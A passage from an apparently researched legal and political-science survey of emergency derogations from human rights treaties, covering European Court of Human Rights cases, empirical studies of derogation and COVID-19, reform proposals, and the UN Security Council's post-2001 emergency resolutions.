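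The margin did not extend to the ban on ill-treatment, which no state may suspend. In 1971 interrogators made 14 men stand against a wall for hours, hooded them, played loud noise and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. The Court called this inhuman and degrading treatment, though the European Commission of Human Rights had earlier called it torture.

The next dispute was about how long police could hold a suspect without taking him to a judge. In *Brogan* (1988), the Court ruled that more than four days was too long under Article 5. Less than a month later, rather than give judges a role in approving detentions, the government derogated from Article 5 and kept its power to hold suspects for up to seven days. In January 1989 police held Peter Brannigan for more than six days and Patrick McBride for more than four.

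According to Statewatch's *Derogation from the convention*, the two men accepted that there was an emergency but argued that the government had derogated because it had lost *Brogan*, not because of events in Northern Ireland. The government said that having judges approve detentions would damage their independence. The men answered that judges already handled search warrants and habeas corpus cases without such damage.

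In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the government by 22 votes to four. It reasoned that the derogation was a genuine response to the emergency because the emergency had never ended. It also noted that detainees could challenge their arrest in court, had a right to see a lawyer after 48 hours, and could see a doctor and have a friend or relative told where they were. In a separate opinion, one judge objected to giving governments a wide margin to decide whether an emergency exists and what measures it requires. The judge also noted that Britain's advisory commission on human rights had suggested some form of judicial review for long detentions.

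*Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) shows how much those safeguards mattered. In November 1992 police in south-east Turkey arrested Zeki Aksoy on suspicion of helping the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and held him for at least 14 days. The Court accepted that PKK violence had created an emergency. But it found 14 days exceptionally long, and Aksoy had had no access to a lawyer, doctor, friend or relative, and no realistic chance of getting a court to review his detention. While he was held, police stripped him, tied his arms behind his back and hung him by them. This was the first treatment that the Court called torture. A gunman shot Aksoy dead in 1994 while his case was pending.

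Three months after the judgment, Turkey cut the maximum police detention in the emergency region from 30 days to ten, still longer than any period the Court had approved. In 1997 the Court also refused to let Turkey rely on its derogation, which covered only the south-east, to justify detaining politicians in Ankara.

### The two emergencies the Strasbourg bodies rejected

The Strasbourg bodies have found only twice that a derogating government faced no emergency. Accounts written before September 2021 often describe the Greek case as the only one, but they are now out of date.

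On 21 April 1967, shortly before an election, Greek army officers seized power. They arrested more than 6,000 opponents and imposed martial law and censorship. On 3 May they told the Council of Europe that Greece was in a state of emergency, but they gave no reasons until September. Greece did not allow individuals to complain to Strasbourg, so the victims depended on other governments to bring a case. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands did so, although none had a national interest in it. Members of the European Commission of Human Rights heard witnesses and travelled to Greece, but cut their visit short because the authorities obstructed it.

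The officers claimed to have prevented a Communist takeover. The Commission found no evidence that one had been imminent, and it did not consider the strikes and demonstrations before the coup much worse than those in other European countries. Its November 1969 report concluded that no emergency had justified the derogation and that the authorities had tortured prisoners. On 12 December the Council's Committee of Ministers, made up of the member governments, met to consider a resolution on Greece. When it became clear that Greece would lose, its foreign minister denounced the Convention and walked out. Greece left the Council of Europe and returned in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

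The second case came from Armenia. Protesters gathered in Yerevan after the February 2008 presidential election, which the opposition said the government had rigged. Police broke up their camp on 1 March. Clashes followed, ten people died, and the president declared a 20-day emergency in the capital that restricted what the media could report. Security officers then stopped an opposition newspaper from printing. Its publisher sued, but the administrative court said it had no jurisdiction over a presidential decree.

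In *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the protests were large and might have led to violence, but held that the government had not shown that they threatened the life of the nation. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Court noted that the demonstrators had been peaceful at first and that the police had used unjustified force, so the government had actively contributed to the escalation. The Court also found the newspaper ban unjustified and said that an emergency must not be a pretext for limiting political debate. In September 2025 it ruled in a separate case that Armenia had violated the right to life over some of the deaths and had failed to investigate them properly.

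These two cases show that the Court's usual deference depends partly on what the parties argue. In the Greek case the other governments disputed the emergency in detail, whereas nobody had disputed it in the cases from Northern Ireland or south-east Turkey. Still, the prisoners in *A. and Others* did dispute the British emergency and lost. Both of the rejected emergencies arose from struggles over who would govern, which is when a ruler has most reason to invent or exaggerate a threat. But the Armenian judgment came more than 13 years after the emergency, when the newspaper's former editor, Nikol Pashinyan, was prime minister, so it embarrassed his predecessors and did little harm to his own government.

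### Turkey after 2016

Turkey's emergency after the attempted coup of July 2016 was the Court's largest test. The Court began by requiring people to seek a remedy in Turkey first. In June 2017 it rejected a dismissed teacher's complaint because he had not yet applied to a new national commission set up to review dismissals by decree. The commission took six years to decide about 127,000 cases, and it reinstated about 18,000 people. The Court could not have handled that many cases itself, but its decision meant that most dismissed workers waited years for any independent review.

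The Court later ruled on the merits of dozens of other complaints. The six below show the range.

| Applicant | What Turkey did | Ruling | Time between them | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehmet Hasan Altan, economist and journalist | Jailed him before trial, September 2016 | March 2018 | 1½ years | Unlawful detention; breach of free expression |
| Alparslan Altan, Constitutional Court judge | Detained him, July 2016 | April 2019 | 2¾ years | Unlawful detention without reasonable suspicion |
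| Osman Kavala, philanthropist | Detained him, October 2017 | December 2019 | 2 years | No reasonable suspicion; the real aim was to silence him |
| Hamit Pişkin, employee of a public agency | Dismissed him, July 2016 | December 2020 | 4½ years | No fair hearing; breach of private life |
| Yüksel Yalçınkaya, teacher | Arrested him, September 2016, and later convicted him | September 2023 | 7 years | Conviction without a proper basis in law; unfair trial; breach of freedom of association |
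| Aydın Sefa Akay, United Nations judge | Detained him, September 2016 | April 2024 | 7½ years | Detention despite diplomatic immunity |

In each case the European Court accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency but still found against Turkey. In Mehmet Hasan Altan's case, it saw no reason to disagree with Turkey's Constitutional Court, which had ruled in January 2018 that his detention was unjustified even in an emergency. The criminal courts in Istanbul had refused to release him despite that ruling.

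Alparslan Altan's case concerned a rule that protected senior judges from arrest unless they were caught in the act. Turkish courts avoided the rule by treating membership of a terrorist group as a continuing crime, which meant a suspected member could be considered caught in the act at any time. The European Court found that this interpretation removed judges' protection from the government.

In Kavala's case the Court avoided the question of strict necessity. Turkey had jailed him under an ordinary criminal law that it had not changed for the emergency and that required evidence of strong suspicion. The derogation therefore had no special measure to cover, and under the ordinary rule he should not have been in prison. The Court used the same reasoning for journalists such as the staff of the newspaper *Cumhuriyet*. Under this reasoning, a government cannot use a derogation to excuse everything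 it does during an emergency.

Pişkin lost his job under a decree that let public bodies dismiss people with suspected links to terrorism. The Court was willing to accept a quick dismissal procedure for people clearly involved in the attempted coup. The decree had not stopped judges from reviewing the reasons for a dismissal, but the Turkish courts had never seriously examined Pişkin's arguments. The Court held that a derogation could not excuse this failure.

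Yalçınkaya's case affected the most people. An emergency decree had removed him from his teaching post, as Strasbourg Observers reported, and a court then sentenced him to more than six years in prison for belonging to the movement the government blamed for the coup. The main evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish courts treated using it as virtually automatic proof of membership, without showing that he had the knowledge and intent the crime required. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, found that this broke the rule against punishment without law, which no state may suspend. With about 8,500 similar complaints pending, it told Turkey to address the problem generally.

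Turkey's compliance has been poor. Mehmet Hasan Altan left prison in June 2018, three months after the European Court ruled in his favour, and a Turkish court later acquitted him. Alparslan Altan stayed in prison because a Turkish court had convicted him a month before his European judgment, which dealt only with his detention before trial. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024 and gave him the same sentence.

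Turkey defied the Court most openly over Kavala. The Court's 2019 judgment called for his immediate release. In February 2020 an Istanbul court acquitted him, but the authorities detained him again the same day on another accusation. In April 2022 a court sentenced him to life in prison. That July the Grand Chamber ruled that Turkey had failed to carry out the 2019 judgment, only the second such ruling in the Court's history. In late 2025, eight years after his arrest, he was still in prison, and the other governments had not suspended Turkey from the Council of Europe. One reason to hesitate was that expulsion would have ended the right of people in Turkey to complain to the Court.

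### France and the newest rulings

In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation for Joël Domenjoud, whose home curfew during the Paris climate summit fell outside France's derogation, but none for his brother Cédric, who was under an identical order. For 17 days in November and December 2015, both had to stay in their home towns, report to the police three times a day and remain indoors from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. Both were left-wing activists with no link to the terrorists who had killed 130 people that November.

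The Court ruled differently on the two brothers because the evidence against them differed. According to intelligence notes, Cédric was at a night attack on a nuclear waste agency's premises, where people threw petrol bombs at police, and the Court thought it reasonable to fear that he would do something similar at the summit. Joël had helped to organise the protest camp nearby, but there was no evidence that he had been violent, and his radical opinions and his brother's record were not enough. The dissenting judge thought the two men's situations too alike for different results. She also wrote that how much people fear the misuse of emergency powers should depend on the kind of regime. Applying that view would give a democracy's first steps towards abuse the least scrutiny.

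The European Court of Human Rights was strict about the reservation to Article 15 that France had made when it joined the Convention, holding that it did not exempt France's emergency law from European supervision. It was more lenient about Cédric's curfew, which it upheld as an ordinary limitation on movement, partly because of the emergency context, so it never had to decide whether the derogation covered him. In *Case of Pagerie v. France* (January 2023), the Court had similarly accepted a 13-month restriction on a man it described as a radicalised Islamist. If an emergency can justify such extensive restrictions as ordinary limitations, governments have less need to derogate, and courts have fewer chances to apply the strict necessity test.

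The European Court of Human Rights' guide to derogations includes no later ruling on whether a derogation was valid. The newest edition, published in translation as *Ghid privind art. 15 din Convenția europeană a drepturilor omului* (2026), covers case law up to 31 August 2026, and its latest additions are the Domenjoud and Akay judgments.

### Has deference made emergencies last longer?

In *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law lecturer Stuart Wallace accuses the Court of "extreme deference". He argues that by accepting long emergencies and weak notices, the Court has helped emergencies become entrenched, meaning that they last so long that emergency rule becomes normal.

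His evidence is a record of all 45 derogations that states had made by 2020, ten of them over COVID-19. They lasted almost four years on average, measured from the first emergency measure to the last. Britain's first derogation for Northern Ireland lasted more than 30 years (11,025 days). A few very long emergencies can raise such an average, and length alone does not prove that a threat has gone, since more than 3,500 people died in the Northern Ireland conflict. Still, it is fair to question whether an emergency that lasts 30 years is exceptional.

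Enforcement of the duty to notify is harder to defend. Even a three-month delay is supposed to be too long, yet Britain took almost six years to report its emergency in Malaya and Singapore, and almost eight to report detention powers on the Isle of Man. For Buganda, Mauritius and Aden, it gave notice only after the measures had ended. Wallace found no repercussions for the Isle of Man delay. In 2020 Serbia gave notice of its COVID-19 measures three weeks late, did not name the articles it was suspending and sent no translation. Three other states also failed to name the articles.

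He also blames long emergencies for lasting expansions of state power in ordinary law. The power to detain terrorism suspects for seven days, which the Court accepted for Northern Ireland, became permanent throughout the United Kingdom in 2000. Parliament doubled the limit to 14 days in 2003 and raised it to 28 in 2006, after refusing the 90 the government wanted. The limit went back to 14 in 2012. When France ended its emergency in 2017, it similarly wrote into ordinary law powers to close places of worship, confine people to an area and set up security zones.

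The British example is less one-sided than Wallace suggests. The law of 2000 made the emergency power permanent and let suspects be held for more days, but it also required a judicial authority, rather than the police or ministers, to approve longer detentions. The Court had asked for this safeguard in *Brogan*, and Britain had derogated to avoid it.

Wallace wants a new protocol to the Convention that would require sunset clauses in emergency measures, regular review within each country and fuller notices. He is sceptical of an older proposal that governments should ask for the Court's opinion before they act. A measure that looks proportionate as written can prove disproportionate when police apply it, and a judge who has approved the text may be slow to condemn the practice. His protocol would also face difficulties, because governments would have to agree to bind themselves more tightly,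 and Russia alone held up an earlier reform of the Court until 2010.

Defenders of the Court argue first that in the days after an attack, a government has intelligence that no foreign judge has, and that a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths. This is a good reason for caution in the first weeks, but a much weaker one in the fifth year, and weaker still when the Court hears the case, because by then the government has had time to produce its evidence. The Commission assessed the situation in Greece from witnesses and documents, and in the Armenian case the Court held that the government had failed to prove its claim.

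The second defence is that strict review could weaken the Court's authority, because the Court has no police force and depends on governments to obey it. If it tells a government at war with insurgents that there is no emergency, the government may ignore it or leave, as Greece did, and later judgments may carry less weight. But the Greek case did not discredit the Convention system. It isolated the junta and showed that membership had conditions, and Greece later returned. The Court accepted Turkey's emergency, but that did not persuade Turkey to free Kavala. Nobody can know whether Turkey would have left if the Court had rejected the emergency outright, so this defence may still be right about the worst case.

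Wallace's own material suggests that a stricter Court might also have the unwanted effect of pushing governments to stretch ordinary law instead of derogating. After losing *A. and Others*, Britain did not derogate again. It used control orders, and British judges came to accept that a curfew of 16 hours a day does not normally amount to detention. Some lawyers call this a "covert derogation". A government will tend to choose whichever route brings less scrutiny, so tighter rules on derogation would help only if judges were just as strict about ordinary limitations.

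The European Court's best rulings have mostly come where national judges had already ruled against the government, as the House of Lords did in *A. and Others* and the Constitutional Court did for Mehmet Hasan Altan. The European Court could then rely on local knowledge and could not easily be accused of second-guessing a government from a distance. This is little help in a country whose ruler already controls the courts.

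### Monitors without binding powers

The UN Human Rights Committee cannot give states binding orders, but besides examining regular reports and individual complaints, it can ask a government for a special report at short notice. It did this with Peru in April 1992, days after President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and began to rule by decree.

The Committee does not use the margin of appreciation, which it explicitly rejected in its 2011 general comment on freedom of expression. Its approach goes back to a complaint against Uruguay, where a military government had stripped people of their political rights for 15 years because they had stood for left-wing parties. Uruguay's notice of derogation gave almost no detail and referred to a situation that everyone supposedly knew about. In 1981 the Committee replied that a state cannot escape its duties merely by invoking exceptional circumstances.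 Even if there had been an emergency, it could not see why restoring peace required taking away those people's political rights for so long.

The Committee can therefore be stricter than the European Court, and sometimes faster. In May 2017 Malaysia deported two Turkish men, whom Turkey then jailed over alleged links to the movement blamed for the coup. Less than two years later the Committee found their detention arbitrary despite Turkey's derogation and called for their release. A strict finding is less risky for the Committee than for a court, because governments do not have to comply with the Committee's findings.

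Politicians have also responded to derogations. In April 2018 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, passed a resolution on derogations after raising concerns about those of Ukraine, France and Turkey, Agence Europe reported. Turkey renewed its state of emergency the same month.

People in Ecuador, Bolivia and El Salvador can complain to the Committee and can also reach the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention and issues binding judgments. All three states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2007 the court ruled against Ecuador over a 1992 emergency decree that sent the armed forces to fight crime across the whole country, with no end date and no list of suspended rights. Under that decree, soldiers and police raided a poor district of Guayaquil and killed three men in their homes. The ruling came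 14 years after the raid, and Ecuador admitted before the court that it had broken the rules on derogation.

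## Do derogation rules change what governments do?

Judgments like the one against Ecuador cover only the cases that somebody brings, and they often come long after the emergency. Political scientists have tried to learn more by comparing many emergencies. They have asked which governments derogate and how those governments then treat people. They have also asked whether the treaty rules affect that treatment, which has proved the hardest question to answer.

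### Which governments derogate

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, counted 586 derogation notices that states had sent under the ICCPR, the ECHR and the American Convention up to 2008. Only 33 states had sent any. Peru had sent 264, largely because its constitution limits an emergency to 60 days and it filed a new notice at each renewal. The researchers therefore recorded whether a state derogated in a given year, not how many notices it sent.

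They also needed to know when states could have derogated but did not. Coders read the US State Department's yearly human rights reports and noted every emergency, whether or not the government had declared one. This produced 1,193 cases from 1977 to 2007, each a year in which a state bound by at least one of the treaties was in an emergency. States derogated in about a fifth of these cases.

The researchers' explanation centres on domestic politics. A government that bans rallies or detains suspects expects trouble from voters, campaign groups and judges. Derogating supports its claim that the crisis is real and the restrictions are lawful and temporary, so these critics may hold back for a while. But it also gives them a standard to judge the government by. If the government has announced a twelve-month suspension of free assembly in one region, anyone can see that police are exceeding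 it when they break up a meeting in another region or in the thirteenth month. A ruler who faces neither real elections nor independent judges gains little from derogating, and a notice may draw attention to repression that would otherwise stay hidden.

The data mostly fit this explanation. Stable democracies had about twice the odds of derogating that other states had, and having a court with power to review the executive's decisions also roughly doubled the odds. But stable democracies without such a court derogated no more often than other countries without one. Governments may therefore derogate more out of concern about judges than about voters. The data cover only whether a court had the formal power of review, though, and some courts are afraid to use it.

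Foreign pressure seemed to matter little. Countries that received more aid from the United States and the European Union, traded more with them, or had ratified more human rights treaties were no more likely to derogate. Hafner-Burton and colleagues concluded that derogation notices matter mainly because people inside the country can use them, whereas the treaties' drafters had expected other governments and international monitors to restrain derogating states.

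In an average year of derogation, 89 per cent of a state's notices gave information about the suspended rights and 86 per cent about how long the suspension would last. Stable democracies gave both kinds of information more often. Where courts could review the executive, the share of notices that gave a duration was about 30 percentage points higher. These figures are higher than the UN Human Rights Committee's complaints about brief notices would suggest, but a notice could count as informative and still have too little detail for a judge to use.

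The explanation fits long derogations less well. It implies that voters and judges will stop believing a democratic government that derogates year after year. Yet Britain, Colombia, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, which the researchers classed as stable democracies with courts that could review government action, all derogated for at least five years running. Israel's derogation had continued without a break since 1991. The researchers pointed out that these countries faced extreme violence and that the measures often fell on foreigners or remote border regions, but they accepted that this did not account for every case.

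Their reply also makes the theory less comforting. If governments derogate to reassure voters, people who cannot vote, or whose votes count for little, get less protection. Britain's detention of foreign nationals after 2001 is an example. David Blunkett, the home secretary who made the derogation order, said that his head would be on the block if he got it wrong. The check on the scheme came from judges, who ruled against it three years later.

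### The selection problem

If governments with strong courts are the most likely to derogate, it is harder to tell whether derogation rules improve their conduct. In an invented example, 20 governments give notice of their emergencies and four of them torture prisoners, while 80 give no notice and 40 of them do. Strong courts may explain both the notice and the better treatment, so the difference would not show that giving notice prevents torture. Those 20 governments might have behaved just as well without a treaty. Social scientists call this a selection problem, because the governments chose for themselves which group to join.

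The bias can also make notification look less effective at limiting abuse than it is. Governments may be more willing to give notice of the most serious emergencies, in which soldiers and police would commit more abuses anyway. Monitors may also watch states that give notice more closely, and so record more of their violations.

*Emergency and Escape* addresses a different part of the problem by comparing only states in an emergency, which keeps peaceful countries from distorting the results. The researchers also ran a matching test, which compares groups of cases that are alike in the respects they can measure, and a statistical model of how countries come to be in an emergency. Their findings held up in both, though they warned that the model rests on strict assumptions. All of these tests concern who derogates. The study did not measure how governments treated people, so its conclusion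 that scholars' fears about derogations were "overstated" goes further than its evidence.

### Rights during notified emergencies

Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, used worldwide data for 1981 to 2008 to test whether governments violated rights more while they were derogating from the ICCPR. He looked at individual rights and at two combined measures.

Non-derogable rights, such as freedom from torture, make a useful test of compliance because a government may not suspend them even in an emergency. A rise in torture therefore shows that a government broke the treaty, while a rise in bans on assemblies does not, because derogation can make those bans lawful.

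The results depended on the type of government. Autocracies increased their violations of both derogable and non-derogable rights. Anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features, increased their violations of some rights of both kinds. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concluded that the ICCPR fails to protect non-derogable rights in the countries where they most need protection.

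This is good evidence that sending a notice did not restrain autocracies, but much weaker evidence that derogating made them worse, because the wars and uprisings that lead a government to derogate also give it reasons to torture. The finding on democracies is also less reassuring than it seems, because a yearly rating of a whole country could easily miss small-scale abuse. Britain, for example, detained only sixteen people under its 2001 derogation.

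Together, the two studies suggest that derogation rules have the least effect where abuse is most likely. The governments that gave the fullest notices had voters and courts that could hold them to account, while autocracies could give notice of an emergency and violate the protected rights anyway.

### Who notified during COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study derogation, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few weeks. *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (Helfer 2021) reports that 101 states declared an emergency in the first half of 2020, but only 14 of the ICCPR's 173 parties had derogated from it by early May. Derogation was more common under the regional treaties. Twelve of the 24 parties to the American Convention had suspended rights under it, and ten of the ECHR's 47 parties had derogated.

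*Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss 2024) lists 92 derogation notices that 23 states had sent under the ICCPR by the end of June 2021. Guatemala sent 18 and Peru 17, while no Nordic country sent any. Latin American states, many of which had derogated before, were prominent, and some other states derogated for the first time. This pattern differs from the one in *Emergency and Escape*, where the main derogators were stable democracies with strong courts.

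The gap between emergencies and notices does not show how many governments broke the rules, because a government that closed schools and banned large gatherings under the ordinary limitation clauses had nothing to notify. A government broke Article 4 if it went beyond those clauses without giving notice. The UN Human Rights Committee evidently thought some states had done this, because in April 2020 it called on states that had derogated without notice to send one. Ethiopia, Namibia, Paraguay, Senegal and Thailand sent notices in June and July, though they may have had reasons other than the Committee's call.

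Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, studied why some states derogated, using more than 70,000 daily observations of states from January 2020 to February 2021. States were more likely to derogate as the World Health Organization issued more statements about the virus and as more people died of it worldwide. Past derogations and a country's legal tradition also helped to explain which states derogated, but the severity of the outbreak at home generally made no difference.

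Comstock argues that governments did not yet know how dangerous the virus was and took the WHO's statements as a guide. The WHO had issued 73 statements by 10 March, when Guatemala became the first state to notify the UN. The argument is plausible, but WHO statements, deaths and emergency laws all multiplied in the same few weeks, and governments also watched their neighbours. This makes it hard to separate the WHO's influence from that of the news. The evidence on domestic deaths is also mixed, because another study Comstock worked on found that states with more COVID-19 deaths were more likely to derogate.

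### Did derogating states behave better?

*Pandemic Pass?* compared the conduct of derogating and non-derogating states among 139 countries over the first 15 months of the pandemic. It used the University of Oxford's tracker of government responses for public health measures and V-Dem's ratings for abuses. After adjusting for cases, deaths, earlier derogations, the rule of law, civil liberties and civil society, it estimated what a typical country would do with and without a derogation in force.

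| Estimated chance that a typical country | With a derogation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| restricted gatherings | nearly 100% throughout | 89% to 91% |
| restricted movement inside the country | nearly 100% in March 2020, 54% in June 2021 | 66% in March 2020, 18% in June 2021 |
| closed public transport | 73% in March 2020, 58% in June 2021 | 23 to 25 points lower |
| had no problems with time limits on its measures | 86% to 89% | about 66% |

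Derogating states used the powers they had announced, and were not much gentler in doing so than states that did not derogate. According to the study's abstract, they did not violate non-derogable rights, but the results showed no measurable difference between the two groups on this point. Derogating states were slightly more likely to have no discriminatory measures at first, but that difference had disappeared by June 2021. They were also somewhat more likely to enforce their measures abusively.

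The researchers suggest that the officials who send notices understand treaty law, while the police who enforce curfews have no training in it. A simpler possible explanation is that police in derogating states had more occasions to use force because those states imposed more restrictions. Either way, notifying the UN did little to protect people from police violence.

The clearest difference was in time limits, but the treaty may have done little to cause it. Article 4 requires a state to report when it ends a derogation, but not to announce an end date in advance. Peru and El Salvador, which both derogated, already had constitutions that set end dates, so they might have set the same dates without any treaty. An end date also means less if the government can keep moving it, and 15 of the 23 states renewed or extended their derogations.

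The design does not solve the selection problem, because no adjustment for civil liberties can capture what a government intended to do. V-Dem's ratings changed too little over the period for the researchers to compare each country before and after it derogated, so they compared different countries, allowing for world region. Chaudhry and colleagues said that their findings were descriptive and did not establish cause.

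*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the same three researchers, examines governments that were weakening checks on their own power. If derogation were a cover for abuse, these governments should have abused it most. Their odds of derogating were nearly four times those of other governments. But among them, those that derogated had better ratings on discrimination and were more likely to avoid abusive enforcement than those that did not. They were not clearly better on non-derogable rights, and they were slightly worse on media restrictions, which were severe in almost all of them.

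These results need even more caution. The researchers used a V-Dem index built from abuses during the pandemic to identify backsliding governments. They took their measures of abuse from the same V-Dem project, so backsliding states were almost bound to look more abusive. All the backsliding states that derogated were in Central or South America, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between regions. The index also missed Hungary, which fell below its threshold for high risk although parliament there had let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date.

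Another difficulty is that domestic law can affect whether a government gives notice. The researchers compared Guatemala and India, both of which they classed as backsliding. Guatemala notified its emergency at once, kept renewing the notice, and in their view behaved better than observers had feared. India sent no notice. Its government locked the country down in March 2020 with four hours' warning, leaving many migrant workers stranded far from home, and used the restrictions to arrest protesters. But India's constitution allows a national emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion, grounds that Parliament had narrowed after Indira Gandhi's emergency, so the government could not have declared one over a virus. This safeguard against false emergencies made India less likely to give the notice that Article 4 requires, because the government could lock the country down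 under ordinary law.

The pandemic studies are some evidence that governments do not use derogations mainly as a licence for abuse, but they give little reason to think that notifying a derogation prevents abuse. A convincing test would need states that notify for reasons unrelated to how they intend to behave, and so far governments have nearly always chosen for themselves whether to notify.

### Helfer's proposals

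Laurence Helfer, the Duke University law professor who worked on the 2011 study, thinks the pandemic exposed a system many states ignore. In *Rethinking Derogations*, he proposed reforms in five areas, which he calls embeddedness, engagement, information, timing and scope. The problem he describes predates the pandemic. The International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, reviewed three decades of practice in its final report on emergencies (2025). It found that governments had declared and notified some emergencies, declared others at home but not notified them, and never declared others. It found no emergency that a government had notified without declaring.

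Embeddedness is how firmly national law incorporates the treaty rules. An official drafting an emergency decree works from the constitution and may never open the ICCPR. Helfer found only one constitution that mentions derogations, Armenia's. He cites a 2018 Dominican law as a rare statute that requires the government to derogate when it declares an emergency. The Dominican Republic sent six notices under the ICCPR during the pandemic, which is consistent with such a law working. Laws like this would also help researchers by removing a government's choice over whether to notify.

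Engagement means contact between international bodies and a government while the emergency lasts, instead of a judgment years later. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had called for this in its April 2018 resolution, which asked the organisation's Secretary General to advise governments considering a derogation and to question those that went ahead. The Secretary General sometimes intervenes. On 24 March 2020 Marija Pejčinović Burić wrote to Orbán about the risk of an emergency with no end date, but Hungary's parliament passed his law six days later. Early contact may work better on a government that cares what the Council thinks of it.

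Some derogation notices give little information. *Pandemic Pass?* found that even during the pandemic, when the UN had explained what it expected, 15 of the ICCPR notices named no article. Vague notices defeat the purpose that *Emergency and Escape* found in derogation, because voters and judges cannot hold a government to commitments it has not stated.

The inter-American system offers a model for the timing of derogations, both how long they last and how quickly they are reviewed. States regularly tell the Organization of American States when a suspension ends, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights can order urgent measures to prevent irreparable harm. In May 2020 its president used this power to address the conditions in which Panama was holding migrants during the pandemic, in a case the court had decided in 2010. The European Court can give advisory opinions, but only when asked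 by the highest courts of states that accept the procedure.

Scope is the most awkward of the five because it includes the boundary between a derogation and an ordinary restriction. Helfer wants more states to use the derogation system properly. But in 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee told states not to derogate from the right of peaceful assembly if they could achieve their aim through ordinary restrictions, and this advice will tend to reduce the number of derogation notices.

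States have not amended Article 4 or Article 15 to adopt any of these reforms. The Dominican law and the Assembly's resolution did not result from Helfer's article, since both predate it. Helfer joined the Human Rights Committee for 2023 to 2026, after the US State Department nominated him, according to Duke Law. That put a leading critic of the system among the 18 people who supervise it, but the notices have not obviously improved. In June 2026, Bolivia's letter was vague and Ecuador's was inaccurate.

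## What happened when international bodies took emergency powers?

The derogation rules are weak, and they bind only states. The founding treaties of international organisations seldom contain an emergency clause that could serve the same purpose. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, compares three cases: the UN Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Health Organization (WHO) during the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the European Union's institutions in the euro crisis that began in 2010.

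He calls these episodes "authority leaps". In each, an organisation abruptly widened its own discretion and justified this as necessary. It took on another body's functions or escaped that body's control, and it also restricted the rights of the states or people it governed. Earlier scholars had mostly studied "mission creep", in which officials slowly stretch their mandate while member states are not paying attention. The leaps happened quickly and in public, and the most powerful member states supported or at least tolerated them.

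Kreuder-Sonnen thinks international organisations can take emergency powers only with the support of their strongest members. They have no police, so they cannot defy those members for long, and the burdens of their emergency measures tend to fall on weaker states. That support also helps explain why the powers last. The states that could take them away are often the ones that benefit from them, changing a treaty needs a very large majority or unanimity, and few courts can hear a challenge.

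The euro crisis fits this account only in part. Greece and other countries that needed emergency loans negotiated from a weak position with the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and had to accept spending cuts and new labour laws. In 2015 the lenders also required Greece to clear economic legislation with them. Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in 2019 that they still held a veto over Greek laws, but Greece had left its last loan programme in August 2018. The permanent bailout fund that eurozone governments created during the crisis does still exist, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2012.

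He later explained in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* when such a power lasts and when it is rolled back. After the crisis, those who gained from the power try to keep it and those who lost try to remove it. Both sides argue about proportionality, meaning whether the threat made the power necessary, whether it worked, and whether its drawbacks were too great. The power survives if its defenders can convince governments, courts and the public that it is proportionate. An organisation might therefore keep a disproportionate power if the threat still frightens people and the drawbacks are hard to see.

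### Laws for every state

The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent and holding a veto. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and every member state must comply with its orders. This makes Chapter VII one of the few emergency constitutions in an international organisation. Before 2001, the Council generally used it for particular situations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

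Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 September 2001, required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds, tighten border controls and share intelligence. It was not limited to any country or conflict and had no end date. Many of its rules came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified, so governments that had not joined the treaty now had to follow much of it.

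The United States wrote most of the resolution, and the Council adopted it without a public debate. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" asked Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador to the UN, in an account quoted by Kreuder-Sonnen. The United States had to change little at home, while weaker Western democracies had to tighten their security laws. Some governments in developing countries used the resolution against their domestic opponents, which was easier because the Council had not defined terrorism.

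Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had taken a power to legislate that states had never given it. The permanent members replied that the Charter covered the measures. They had a reasonable case on the text, which does not require a threat to peace to come from a particular place or sanctions to end on a particular date. But states had long understood that they were free to decline a treaty, and the resolution removed that choice. No court has the power to annul a Council resolution, so the dispute has never had an authoritative answer.

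The Council legislated again in April 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. This time the Council held open debates. Brazil and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, argued that the Charter did not let the Council make general laws, and that one body should not both write the rules and enforce them. Supporters answered that weapons of mass destruction in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger to mankind, and dismissed the Charter objections as "legal niceties". The objectors won a few changes to the wording.

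By 2014, when Resolution 2178 required states to prosecute people who travelled abroad to join groups such as Islamic State, few governments objected. The Council added more rules on border security and information sharing in 2017. Such resolutions had become an ordinary tool, though the Council has used them sparingly. Kreuder-Sonnen lists four in 16 years, all on terrorism or weapons that terrorists might use.

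### The blacklist and the Kadi judgments

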